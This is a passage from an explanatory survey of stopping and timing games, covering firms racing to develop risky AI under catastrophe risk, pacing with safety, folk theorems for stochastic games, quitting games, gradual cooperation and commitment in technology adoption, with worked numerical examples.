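Even the lower bound on the frontier is well past the planner's frontier. The whole gap comes from rivalry over shares, since both bounds fall to 1.01 when γ = 0.

In this contest, every equilibrium ends at 3.47. A firm that stops first does better the later it stops, because it falls less far behind and each year it waits delays the rival's stop by less than half a year. A firm planning to stop first before 3.47 would therefore do better to wait until 3.47. If the rival stopped in the meantime, the firm would be the second to stop, which is better still, and otherwise both would stop at 3.47. Fudenberg and Koh show that when shares react much more strongly to a lead, the firms may instead stop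 at two different dates, both before the frozen-rival point.

### Stopping as disarmament

Suppose the firms agree to stop together at 1.01. From then on, the agreement is worth 6.78 to each of them. A firm that cheats has a rival who will stay at 1.01 forever, so it continues until

0.3 + 1/(1 + e^(x − 1.01)) = 0.2e^(0.4x),

which happens at about 2.34. By going that far it accepts a 41% chance of disaster, which the honest firm has to bear as well.

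| From technology 1.01 onwards | Value to this firm | Value to its rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stop at 1.01 | 6.78 | 6.78 |
| This firm goes on to 2.34, the rival stops | 9.31 | 1.96 |
| Both go on to 3.47 | 4.46 | 4.46 |

The values are ordered like the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated game, the firm that kept the agreement could respond in the next round. Here it cannot, because its only possible threat was to continue developing, and it gave that up by keeping the agreement. The agreement is therefore not even a Nash equilibrium.

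In the other games, players who stay too long can usually be punished because the others are still active. In this race, the agreement requires everyone to stop at the same moment. By the time anyone can see that a firm has stayed, the firm that could have punished it has stopped for good. The first of the three conditions for punishment, that someone can still act, is therefore not met.

A firm could try to protect itself by waiting until it sees the other stop, but if both wait, neither stops. At 3.47 a firm no longer needs protection, because a rival left alone at that point would want to stop anyway.

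Races can also end with a move that comes too early. In the winner-takes-all model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), the first player to deploy a very powerful AI system ends the contest, and the rival cannot respond. Each player compares deploying first with coming second. A failed deployment would ruin both players in either case, so the severity of ruin does not affect the comparison or delay deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a higher risk shortens the race.

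### When nobody notices that a firm has stopped

The upper bound relies on each firm seeing at once that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider news that arrives after a random delay. If it arrives at rate ω, the average delay is 1/ω years.

The example uses simpler profits, e^(αx − βy), and a constant risk λ, where β measures how much a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits. With r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5 but exposes them to a risk of 1. The frozen-rival point is therefore at zero, and firms that saw each other perfectly would stop immediately.

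All values are now multiples of a firm's current yearly profit. If both firms stop, each gets 1/r = 10. If both race forever, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18. A firm that stops while its rival never finds out gets 1/(r + λ + β), or 0.74. If the rival stops as soon as it learns the news, the first firm to stop gets

0.74 + 9.26 · ω/(ω + 1.35).

This equals the value of racing when ω is 1/15, or in general rα/(λ − α + β). If news arrives more slowly than that, perpetual racing is self-enforcing, because neither firm wants to stop first if it expects the other to race until it gets news. Disaster is then certain eventually.

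The news has to be very slow for this to happen. At a rate of 1/15, it takes 15 years on average, while disaster takes one, so the news arrives before disaster in only one case in 16. Even this small chance makes a firm indifferent, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing. Below the threshold, both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, because a firm that is confident its rival has stopped has no reason to go on, whether or not the news has reached it.

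With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends the race in finite time, but there may first be a war of attrition because each firm would rather stop second. If news arrives at a rate of 10 per year, taking about five weeks on average, a firm that stops first gets 8.90 and one that races until it learns of the other's stop gets 9.53. A year of joint racing reduces each firm's payoff by about 7.5, so the 0.63 gain from stopping second offsets only about a month of it. Fudenberg and Koh prove for a wider class of games that, once news is fast enough, the expected overshoot beyond the frozen-rival point shrinks in proportion to the news delay.

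Doubts about the rival can do more damage than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, and news takes two years on average. The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* imply that the firms race forever in every equilibrium if each gives the other less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a rational firm does better by stopping first and hoping that its rival follows. If each firm gives the other a 50% chance of being rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%.

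Faster news does not always help these firms. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival responds sooner, but a firm also loses less by racing on until the rival has proved that it stopped. If each firm gives the other about an 8% chance of being rational, they can stop together when news takes more than about 2.3 years. When it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than seven months.

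### If a firm could restart

If a firm in the contest for market share could restart immediately and at no cost after stopping, the firms could agree to stop at 1.01 and to race to 3.47 if either went further. A firm that cheated would gain almost nothing before its rival reacted, and its continuation payoff would then be 4.46 instead of 6.78. The threat is credible because a firm does best to keep up with a rival that is racing to 3.47. Falling behind would reduce its profits without reducing the danger. The planner's timing would then be an equilibrium outcome.

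In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can pause and resume development, though their model also differs from the first in other ways. At any moment, each firm can choose any development speed between 0 and 1. A safety level, which represents the progress of safety research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below this level, but once the frontier is above it, disaster arrives at a rate that never falls as the gap grows. After a pause, the danger lasts until the safety level catches up with the frontier, whereas stopping in the first model ends the danger at once.

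Profits are again e^(αx − βy), with α greater than β, so both firms gain if both advance equally. If they start level with each other and with safety, they can pace, which means that both advance at speed g and never face any risk. Or both can race at full speed. With a constant risk λ above the safety level, the two plans are worth

P = 1/[r − g(α − β)] and R = 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

per unit of initial profit. With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 1/2 and λ = 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.345. Pacing is then the best plan for firms that stay level with each other.

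If the risk grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant risk that would give racing from the safety level the same value as the growing risk does. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing exactly when the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.5 in the example.

### The threat of a race

Under a grim trigger, which punishes any deviation permanently, each firm paces as long as both have always paced and races forever once either deviates. Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent joint pacing is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome if and only if each firm earns at least as much from pacing as from racing at every point along the path. The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one, but requires that the risk never exceed (1 − g)α, where α is the smallest proportional gain in profit from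 a unit of a firm's own progress.

The payoff condition is necessary because nobody can stop a firm from racing. If a firm races when level with its rival, it sets the frontier itself, and the most damage its rival can do is to race too. The firm is therefore sure of at least R, which is 0.345 in the example. If pacing were worth less than R, the firm would race, and no threat could deter it.

The limit on the risk makes the punishment credible. Suppose both firms are supposed to race and one considers holding back, so that it ends up a distance d behind where racing would have taken it. This reduces the logarithm of its profit by at least αd. In return it may reduce the danger, if it is the firm at the frontier. A race moves away from safety at speed 1 − g, so a frontier that is d lower reaches each level of danger at most d/(1 − g) later. If the risk never exceeds λ̄, the firm avoids at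 most λ̄d/(1 − g) of accumulated risk. Racing is at least as good if

λ̄ ≤ (1 − g)α.

In the example, the limit is 1 and the risk is 0.9. A firm that held back by d would lose 2d and save at most 1.8d, so it prefers to race.

Under this threat, a firm that leaves the safety level can expect at most 0.345 from then on, compared with 0.4 if it stays. The firm has no time to build up a lead because its rival reacts immediately. No punishment could be harsher, because each firm can secure the value of racing whatever its rival does.

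Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard of 0.9 in one of their examples, but their theorem on grim trigger does not cover that example because the risk rises without limit as the frontier moves away from safety. The threat to race is still credible. They show that, with exponential profits, a firm whose rival always races does best to race too, at any distance from safety, as long as the effective hazard is at most (1 − g)α.

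### Pacing without a long memory

The firms can pace with Markov strategies, without a grim trigger. In the Markov equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it, which can mean pausing or slowing down until the other catches up. Firms that are level with each other and with safety advance together at speed g. With exponential profits, this is an equilibrium whenever the payoff condition for grim trigger holds, which in the example means an effective hazard of at least 0.5. It does not require a limit on the risk.

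Remembering past moves does not help the firms here because the current state already contains what they need to know. If one firm races ahead, its rival can respond to the more advanced technology without remembering how the lead arose.

The effective hazard also determines whether racing can be an equilibrium:

| Effective hazard in the example | Racing | Permanent pacing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium outcome |
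| From 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The second column refers to a Markov equilibrium in which the firms race whatever the state. At 0.9, both racing and pacing are possible, and one firm alone can't move the pair from one to the other. Suppose a firm at the safety level has a lead of 0.1 over a rival that always races. It gets 0.3448 if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it slows to the safe speed until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off pacing. Above 1, a firm gains from slowing down for a while even against a rival that always races, so always racing is no longer a best reply.

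Firms can sometimes do better with strategies that use a longer memory than they can by pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a constant risk between the two cutoffs when r + λ is less than α. Under that condition, a firm's expected discounted profit grows while it develops alone, despite the risk. The firms take turns, with one developing at full speed while the other waits. If either breaks the sequence, both race forever.

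The condition does not hold in the main example, where r + λ is 3.9 and α is 2. Suppose instead that α = 2, β = 1.5, r = 1, g = 1/2 and λ = 0.3. Pacing is then worth 1.33 and joint racing 1.25, but an equilibrium in which the firms take turns gives each more than 2. They gain by accepting the risk of moving ahead of the safety level. A planner who counts only the two firms' profits would therefore not always choose pacing, even if everyone else would prefer it.

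### Progress that rivals cannot see

The threat to race works because a firm notices a departure at once, but AI companies may use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. A capability becomes visible to rivals and affects profits and risk only once a firm deploys it.

During the lag, a cheat can race while its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the cheat is (1 − g)L ahead, and it keeps this lead because nobody can develop at more than full speed. In the main example, the value of cheating, measured from the date when the first hidden progress is deployed, works out at

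B(L) = 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L).

With no lag this is 0.345, the value of racing. It rises with the lag and reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, at L ≈ 0.61. Permanent pacing is a Nash equilibrium outcome for shorter lags but not longer ones. The cutoff is not a forecast for real companies. If the yearly discount rate is 10%, the model's rate of 3 per unit of time makes each unit about 30 years long and the cutoff about 18 years.

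At an effective hazard of 1 or more, the length of the lag doesn't matter, because pacing is the best reply to a rival that keeps pacing whatever happens. Below 0.5, pacing fails at any lag. Between these levels, firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow the work from inside the company. An evaluator could shorten the time a firm can cheat undetected, but the threat of retaliation works only if the rival can still speed up when it learns of the cheating.

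## Does patience restore the planner's timing when exit is final?

In a repeated game, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome, because a long punishment outweighs the gain from a single deviation. Stopping games seem to be different, since the players in the game with the slowly growing pot did not discount the future at all and still stopped immediately.

Suppose they do discount it, with a discount factor of δ. At the last date before the split, waiting is worth δ(1 + g)/2 of the current pot to each player and leaving alone is worth s. The players can therefore wait only if

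δ ≥ 2s/(1 + g).

If a lone stopper takes 75% of the pot and the pot grows by 60% a period, a player needs a discount factor of at least 0.94 to be willing to wait. If the pot grows by 25%, the player would need a discount factor of 1.2, which is impossible. Patience brings the value of waiting closer to its undiscounted level but can't raise it above that level.

### Folk theorems for games with a changing state

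A stochastic game is like a repeated game, except that the payoffs in each round depend on a state that the players' actions can change. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the folk theorem to such games for players who see each other's actions. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2011) extended it to players who see only the state and imperfect public signals of what the others did.

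Both results require that, as δ approaches 1, the set of feasible average payoffs and each player's minimax payoff approach limits that do not depend on the current state. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, guarantee this by assuming that no single player can prevent the others from eventually bringing the game to any given state. They cite a model in which firms gain know-how through sales and lose it through forgetting, so no lead is permanent.

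An earlier version of the 2011 paper, by Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), has a simple example in which two partners take turns being in charge. The one in charge can be selfish, which gives each partner 1, or generous, which gives the other partner 3 and herself nothing. The other partner takes over with probability 90% after a selfish choice and 10% after a generous one. By being selfish, the partner in charge therefore gets more now and also tends to hand over sooner to someone who might be generous. Each partner gets 1 a round if both are always selfish, and an average of 1.5 a round in the long run if both are always generous.

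The partners see only who is in charge, but a quick handover suggests a selfish choice. If the partners are very patient, this evidence is enough to support equilibria in which each gets almost 1.5. If handovers were equally likely after both choices, nobody could detect selfishness, and each would get 1 in every equilibrium.

### What a final exit changes

Now suppose that the partner in charge can also leave for good and receive e a round from then on. The partners can reach many pairs of average payoffs before an exit, but only one afterward, when no decisions remain. The long-run average payoffs they can reach therefore depend on whether someone has left, which the folk theorems rule out by assumption.

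In Fudenberg and Yamamoto's proof, players follow a simple plan until the game returns to its starting state, and their payoffs from then on depend on how they seem to have behaved. Once someone has left for good, the game never returns to the state in which everyone was active.

Patience normally makes the state that follows a deviation unimportant. If that state has a 10% chance of ending each round, it accounts for about 9% of a player's discounted future when δ is 0.99 and about 1% when δ is 0.999. A state that never ends accounts for all of it at any discount factor.

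If both partners are always generous, the one in charge expects an average of 0.3δ/(1 − 0.8δ) a round, where δ is the discount factor. This approaches 1.5 as δ approaches 1. If leaving pays 1.2, she prefers to stay when δ is at least about 0.95. If leaving pays 1.6, no discount factor is high enough to make her stay. No other plan can keep both partners either, because together they never get more than 3 a round.

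These theorems also depend on whether patience means caring about the distant future or being able to react quickly. They hold the chance of a change of state in each round fixed while δ approaches 1, so the state changes many times before discounting makes later payoffs negligible. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, instead shorten the rounds while holding fixed the annual discount rate and how often the state changes in a year. They prove a different folk theorem, in which the starting state still matters.

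The risk of a permanent end can also limit how much patience is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma where cooperation needed a δ of one half, a 60% chance that each round is the last would prevent cooperation even between players who do not discount. Luo (2025), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived opponents, where everyone's actions affect the chance that the game ends. For example, an entrant might drive a firm out before the firm can build a reputation for fighting entry. Luo finds that if the game is likely enough to continue, history-dependent strategies can give the long-lived player the payoff from committing to an action in advance, but Markov strategies can do so only if the opponents think the player might really be committed.

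### A game in which patience makes no difference

*Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game* (Sorin, 1986) gives an example in which the equilibrium payoffs are the same at every discount factor. In each round, player 1 decides whether to stop while player 2 chooses Left or Right. If player 1 stops, both players receive their payoffs from that round forever. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

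| | Player 2 plays Left | Player 2 plays Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 stops | 1, 0 in every round from now on | 0, 2 in every round from now on |
| Player 1 continues | 0, 1 in this round | 1, 0 in this round |

He would like to stop when she plays Left, but she would like him to stop when she plays Right. A planner would have him stop immediately while she plays Right, for a total payoff of 2.

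The minimax payoffs are 1/2 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. If the folk theorem applied, patient players could do better. For example, if player 1 stopped in the first round and player 2 chose her action by tossing a fair coin, they would get 1/2 and 1 on average. Sorin proved that the minimax payoffs are the only Nash equilibrium payoffs for every discount factor below 1.

In the equilibrium that Sorin gives, she plays Left half the time and he stops with some probability s in each round. She must be indifferent between her two actions. We can express payoffs as averages per round, so that the current round has a weight of 1 − δ. Playing Left gives her 1 in this round if he continues, which is worth (1 − s)(1 − δ). Playing Right gives her 2 forever if he stops, which is worth 2s. What she can expect after he continues is the same in both cases, so

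s = (1 − δ)/(3 − δ).

| Discount factor | Chance that he stops in a round | Average round in which he stops | Payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 3 | 1/2 and 2/3 |
| 0.9 | 4.8% | 21 | 1/2 and 2/3 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 201 | 1/2 and 2/3 |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 2,001 | 1/2 and 2/3 |

Greater patience reduces the loss from each round of delay, but the player who stops delays for proportionally longer. At every discount factor, the rounds before he stops carry two thirds of the total discounted weight. The players' payoffs sum to 1 in each of those rounds and to 1.5 on average afterwards, so the weighted average of the sum is 7/6.

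More elaborate strategies do not help. Let w be the most that player 2 gets in any equilibrium, whatever it makes the players remember. Sorin shows that both players must randomise in its first round. No continuation can promise her more than w, so he must be unlikely enough to stop for Left to be worth w, and likely enough to stop for Right to be worth w. Combining the two conditions gives

3(1 − δ)w ≤ 2(1 − δ).

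The factor 1 − δ cancels, so w is at most 2/3 however patient she is. A similar argument limits him to 1/2.

If the players do not discount and care only about their long-run average, the equilibrium payoffs are all the pairs (a, 2(1 − a)) with a between 1/2 and 2/3, from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3). None of these is the pair that discounting players get.

These equilibria use history-dependent strategies. She plays Left with probability a in each round, and he keeps track of how often she has done so. If she plays Left too rarely, hoping that he will stop while she plays Right, he becomes much less likely to stop, and she gets no more than a from waiting. If she plays Left more often, he will probably stop in a round when she plays Left. She therefore can't gain by changing the frequency, and he almost certainly stops eventually. The wait may be very long, but the players lose nothing by it because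 a finite number of rounds doesn't affect a long-run average. Players with a discount factor below 1 always lose from the delay, so even extreme patience does not bring them close to this outcome.

The planner's sum of 2 is out of reach even without discounting. It would give player 1 nothing, and he can secure about 1/2.

### Three players who take turns

In 2001, Solan and Vieille introduced quitting games, which are among the simplest games with a final exit. In each round, every player continues or quits. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, and the payoffs depend only on who quits in that round. The players do not discount the future, so they are as patient as possible. Nothing changes while the game is running, so a Markov strategy is a fixed probability of quitting in each round.

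Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze showed in 1997 that three players may need something more complicated. The game in the next table is an example.

| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 alone | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 alone | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
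| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player quits with a fixed probability. Player 1 gets 3 if player 3 quits and 0 if player 2 quits, so player 1 would rather wait if player 3 is likely to quit and would rather quit if player 2 is likely to. Player 1 is willing to quit only if player 2 is more likely to quit than player 3, or if neither ever quits. By the same calculation, player 2 needs player 3 to be more likely to quit than player 1, and player 3 needs player 1 to be more likely to quit than player 2. These three conditions can't all hold. If only one player ever quits, the player who would get 0 does better by quitting first.

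The players can solve the problem by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 in the first round, player 2 in the second and player 3 in the third, and then the cycle starts again. On their own turn, each player gets 1 by quitting and can expect 1 by waiting. Player 1 can expect 1 before player 2's turn and 2 before player 3's, and can't gain by quitting in either round. The same holds for the other two.

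Whenever one player exits alone, the players get 4 in total, the most a planner could achieve. Strategies that depend on the date therefore reach the planner's total here, although no equilibrium in Markov strategies exists. The rotation works without punishment because each player knows who may quit next.

With more players, it is not even clear that an approximate equilibrium always exists. *Absorption Paths and Equilibria in Quitting Games* explains the difficulty.

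If a player's probability of quitting in each round rises from zero to one in a million, the player goes from never quitting to eventually quitting. As the 2020 paper points out, such a tiny change in strategy can change the payoffs abruptly, so the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists do not work.

Solan proved in 1999 that every three-player quitting game has an approximate equilibrium. According to *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (2017), there is always one in which either the players use fixed probabilities or at most one player might quit in any round. Solan and Vieille then found a four-player game with no approximate equilibrium of either form. *ε-Equilibria in Quitting Games* (2011) reports that the simplest equilibrium of that game repeats every two rounds.

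Several later results avoid the problem by adding a source of chance. In *Sunspot Equilibrium in General Quitting Games* (2018), the players see a public random signal in every round and use it to decide who might quit. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018) shows that players can produce such a signal themselves if at least two have more than one way to continue. In the stopping games of Simon and colleagues, chance events within the game provide this randomness. But an ordinary quitting game has no chance events, so the question remains open for four or more players.

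The same question is open for stochastic games in general. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (2025) settles it for some games in which players get nothing until the game ends and a positive payoff afterwards, provided the combinations of actions that end the game meet a certain condition. *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) still describes the general problem for three or more players as unsolved.

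### Cooperation that can only grow

Patience is more useful when each irreversible step involves only part of what is at stake. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who choose how much to cooperate in each period and can never reduce their level. Cooperation lowers the payoff of the player who provides it and raises the other's. If one player fails to raise their level, the other can punish them only by no longer raising their own.

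In one of their examples, a player at cooperation level c whose partner is at level d earns d − c²/2 per period. The efficient level is 1, where each earns 1/2. If the players could reduce their cooperation, grim trigger would let them start at 1 immediately, provided δ were at least 1/2. When they can't, a player who stays at 0 while the partner moves to 1 gets 1 in every period, and the partner has no way to punish this.

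The players therefore take each step only if a later step will reward them for it. If cooperation ever reached its final level, they would have no reason to take the last step, so cooperation must keep rising without ever reaching that level.

Lockwood and Thomas show that on the best symmetric path, each player is always indifferent between raising their level and stopping for good. We can therefore compare stopping now with raising the level once more and stopping in the next period. Going from c(t−1) to c(t) costs the player (c(t)² − c(t−1)²)/2 in this and every later period. In return, the partner goes from c(t) to c(t+1), which benefits the player from the next period on. The two are equal when

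(c(t)² − c(t−1)²)/2 = δ[c(t+1) − c(t)].

If δ is 0.8, the best path starts at 0.4 and continues with 0.5, 0.556 and 0.593. It is at 0.69 in the tenth period and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. The first step lowers the payoff of the player who takes it by 0.08 a period, which equals the discounted value of the partner's next step of 0.1.

The path approaches δ and stops short of 1 because raising cooperation reduces a player's own payoff more at higher levels. At a level of about c, a small step reduces it by c times the step's size, so the next step must be c/δ times as large to compensate. Once c is above δ, each step would have to be larger than the one before, and cooperation would soon exceed the efficient level, where further steps no longer benefit the players jointly.

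In general, Lockwood and Thomas find that cooperation approaches the level at which a small increase by one player lowers that player's payoff by δ times as much as an equal increase by the partner would raise it. At the efficient level, the two effects are equal in size. If payoffs change smoothly with cooperation, the players therefore fall short of the efficient level at any δ below 1.

The shortfall disappears as players become more patient. In the example, each player's average payoff is δ/2, so players with a δ of 0.99 get 99% of the efficient payoff. They still have to build cooperation gradually, but the early periods matter less.

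Whether patience restores the planner's timing depends on whether players can divide cooperation into small steps. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which cooperating at level c costs a player 0.5c a period and gives the partner c, but at the full level of 1 the partner's benefit jumps to 2. The efficient payoff is therefore 1.5 each. Nobody takes the last step, because the partner could not reward it with a further step. However patient the players are, their average payoffs cannot rise above about 0.5.

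Being able to undo even a little cooperation can make a large difference. Lockwood and Thomas find that if players can reduce their level of cooperation by some fixed percentage each period, however small, sufficiently patient players can reach the efficient level immediately. A deviator gains more by cutting back than by keeping cooperation constant, but the partner can also cut back, period after period.

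### Contributing in stages

Marx and Matthews (2000) apply a similar idea to a public project to which players contribute over time. Suppose each unit of money gives each of two players benefits worth 0.6. Together they gain 1.2 from a unit, but neither would pay for it alone. Lockwood and Thomas show that this is a special case of their model if completing the project brings no extra bonus. With a benefit of v per unit, the players contribute only if

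δ > (1 − v)/v,

which is 2/3 in the example. At or below that, nobody contributes anything in any equilibrium.

If δ is 0.9 and each player's share of the project is 100, each contributes 25.9 in the first period, then 19.2, then 14.2, and so on. After ten periods they have contributed 95% of the total. Contributing 1 has a net cost of 0.4 to a player, and the partner's next contribution of 0.74 is worth 0.4 to that player after discounting. Because costs and benefits are proportional to the amount contributed, the contributions can keep shrinking, and the project approaches completion at any δ above the threshold. If there were a known last period, cooperation would unravel, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

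In Admati and Perry's (1991) model, players take turns contributing, and larger contributions are disproportionately costly, which gives players another reason to proceed in stages. But if neither player would complete the project alone, neither contributes, even if both would gain from having it. Lockwood and Thomas note that this result may disappear when players contribute simultaneously. In their own model with linear costs and benefits, the order of moves hardly matters to patient players, because a player who skips a turn still loses the partner's later contributions.

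### Leaving in steps

Patience can offset irreversibility when the cooperative act is the irreversible one. In these models, a player breaks the agreement by taking no further steps, but still wants the partner to take more. The more the player values the future, the more the partner's further steps are worth to that player. When a player exits early, the deviation itself is irreversible, and the player may not need anything more from the others.

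Lockwood and Thomas mention a declining industry in which firms should reduce their capacity but each would rather let the other do it. Patient firms with many small plants could close them in turn, with each closure depending on the one before. If each firm has only one plant, it can cooperate only by closing that plant, and there is no later step to reward it for doing so.

Smaller steps can also limit the damage from early exits. Suppose the slowly growing pot consists of ten equal boxes, and the players can open only one box at each date. The shares are the same as before, and unopened boxes stay in the game. At date 2, a player still gets more by opening a box alone (0.94) than by leaving it until the split (0.78), so both players open one. At date 1, opening a box alone gives only 0.75. With a single pot, the players stopped early because they knew that nothing would be left to wait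 for after date 2. Now nine boxes will be left, so waiting until date 2 is an equilibrium. Each player gets half of the box opened at date 2, worth 0.63, and half of the other nine at the split, worth 7.03. The total is 7.66, compared with 7.81 under the planner's timing and only 4 when the whole pot was at stake at once, which was half of the 8 it held at date 0.

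## What can commitments and payments achieve where punishment fails?

Players who can't punish an exit may still be able to change the game before anyone is tempted to leave, by binding themselves to a date or a promise or by attaching a payment to leaving. Neither commitments nor payments are sure to help, because a player locked into a plan can't respond to what the others do, and the plan that is best for one player may be bad for the group.

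### Fixing a date in advance

In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology*, firms fix their adoption dates in advance, while in Fudenberg and Tirole's model they can respond to each other at any moment. *Timing of Technology Adoption and Product Market Competition* (Milliou and Petrakis, 2009) sets out both games, with formulas that are easy to apply to an example.

Suppose two firms each earn 4 a year with their old machines. If only one has a new machine, it earns 8 and its rival earns 2. If both have one, each earns 5. The interest rate is 10%, and the machine costs 100e^(−0.1t) at date t. A firm that waits saves 10e^(−0.1t) a year from the falling price and the same amount in interest. It should adopt when this total saving falls to the extra yearly profit the machine would bring.

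The first machine raises its owner's profit by 4 a year, so the first firm adopts when 20e^(−0.1t) = 4, after 16.1 years. The second firm gains 3 a year (5 instead of 2) and adopts after 19.0 years. These dates are an equilibrium if the firms must fix them in advance. The first firm's payoff, discounted to today, is 39.50 and the second's is 38.25, although the firms are identical.

A planner would buy fewer machines. One machine raises the firms' joint profits from 8 to 10 a year, and a second adds nothing. The planner would therefore have one firm adopt after 23.0 years and the other never adopt.

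### The race to adopt

Now suppose the firms can react at every moment. If one adopts before 19.0 years, the other still does best to adopt at 19.0. But the firm that was going to be second can now adopt just before 16.1 years and take the better role. Its rival can foresee this and adopt earlier still. The race stops only at a date when being first is worth no more than being second.

Let u = e^(−0.1t) be the value today of one unit of money due at date t. If a firm adopts first at a date t earlier than 19.0 years, it gets 35.5 + 40u − 100u², and its rival gets 42.25 − 20u. These payoffs are equal at u = 0.45, after 8.0 years. One firm adopts then, after waiting about half as long as it would have with a secure lead, and both get 33.25. The threat of preemption eliminates the leader's advantage and leaves the follower worse off too.

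| Outcome | First adoption (years) | Second adoption (years) | First adopter | Other firm | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates fixed in advance | 16.1 | 19.0 | 39.50 | 38.25 | 77.75 |
| Race | 8.0 | 19.0 | 33.25 | 33.25 | 66.50 |
| Late joint adoption | 30.0 | 30.0 | 40.25 | 40.25 | 80.50 |
| Planner | 23.0 | Never | 43.00 | 38.00 | 81.00 |

The ability to react also makes a much better outcome possible. If both firms wait for 30.0 years and adopt together, each gets 40.25. A firm that adopts earlier gets at most 39.50, because its rival then adopts after 19.0 years instead of 30.0 and ends the lead sooner. This response is credible, since a firm that has fallen behind gains 3 a year by catching up. It doesn't require a long memory, because the state includes who has already adopted.

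Firms that have fixed their dates can't do this. If one is committed to adopting in year 30, the other can adopt at 16.1 years, keep its lead for almost 14 years and get 42.50.

Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, states when late joint adoption is an equilibrium in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Each firm must earn at least as much from adopting jointly at the best joint date as from adopting first at the best date for doing so. In the example, this holds as long as a lone adopter earns no more than 9 a year. If a lone adopter earns 8 a year, the firms can agree on any joint date between 19.9 and 30.0 years.

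Steg also shows that the agreement is fragile. If the firms can adopt only at set dates, however close together, the only symmetric equilibrium is a race. Just before year 30, a firm that adopts one period early earns 4 a year more during that period and gives up a saving of only about 1 a year. Its rival would therefore adopt one period before that, and the agreement unravels as it did with the growing pot. Late joint adoption survives only if firms can respond without delay, or if they ignore very small gains.

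### When one firm can commit

Suppose only one firm can publicly commit to an adoption date, and it chooses 16.1 years. The other firm could still adopt first, but its lead would be short and it would get at most 38.00. It instead follows at 19.0 years, which gives it 38.25. Both firms are much better off than in the race, because the committed firm no longer has to defend its place and its rival knows it won't adopt before 16.1 years.

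Sun (2025), in *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games*, studies firms whose products improve the longer they wait to launch them. If only one firm can commit, it earns more than its rival, whether it enters first or second. When firms can choose whether to commit, either both commit or only one does, depending on the order of moves.

A race may also fail to start when payoffs vary at random. In the model in *Equilibria in Continuous Time Preemption Games with Spectrally-Negative Markovian Payoffs* (Thijssen, 2012), players race only if they have time to settle who goes first. Otherwise, neither wants to risk both moving at once, and in every equilibrium one player moves when an appointed leader would.

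### A promise not to leave first

Xu asks whether a similar commitment can help partners who race to leave. One partner, Susan, promises not to leave before the other, Frank, but she may still close the project once he has left.

By Xu's Theorem 2, the game then has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, apart from differences at single points. If the partners rely on each other enough for the planner's timing to be an equilibrium outcome, the promise makes it the only one by removing the equilibrium in which both try to leave first. One partner's promise is therefore enough to achieve full implementation in these partnerships.

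If the partners rely on each other less, Frank leaves alone at moderately high profitability and stays at higher and lower levels, except that he and Susan still leave together when profitability is very low. For example, in the earlier partnership with the curse of profitability, a leaver keeps 96% of the revenue and running the project alone costs four times as much. Both partners try to leave whenever profitability is between 2 and 98 if there is no promise, but Xu's conditions imply that with the promise, Frank leaves alone only between about 7.2 and 12.5.

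| Profitability | Each, without a promise | Susan, after promising | Frank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.57 | 5.62 | 6.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 9.35 | 11.36 |
| 3 | 9.67 | 16.50 | 21.08 |
| 10 | 78.08 | 64.00 | 92.16 |
| 30 | 274.03 | 278.83 | 290.80 |

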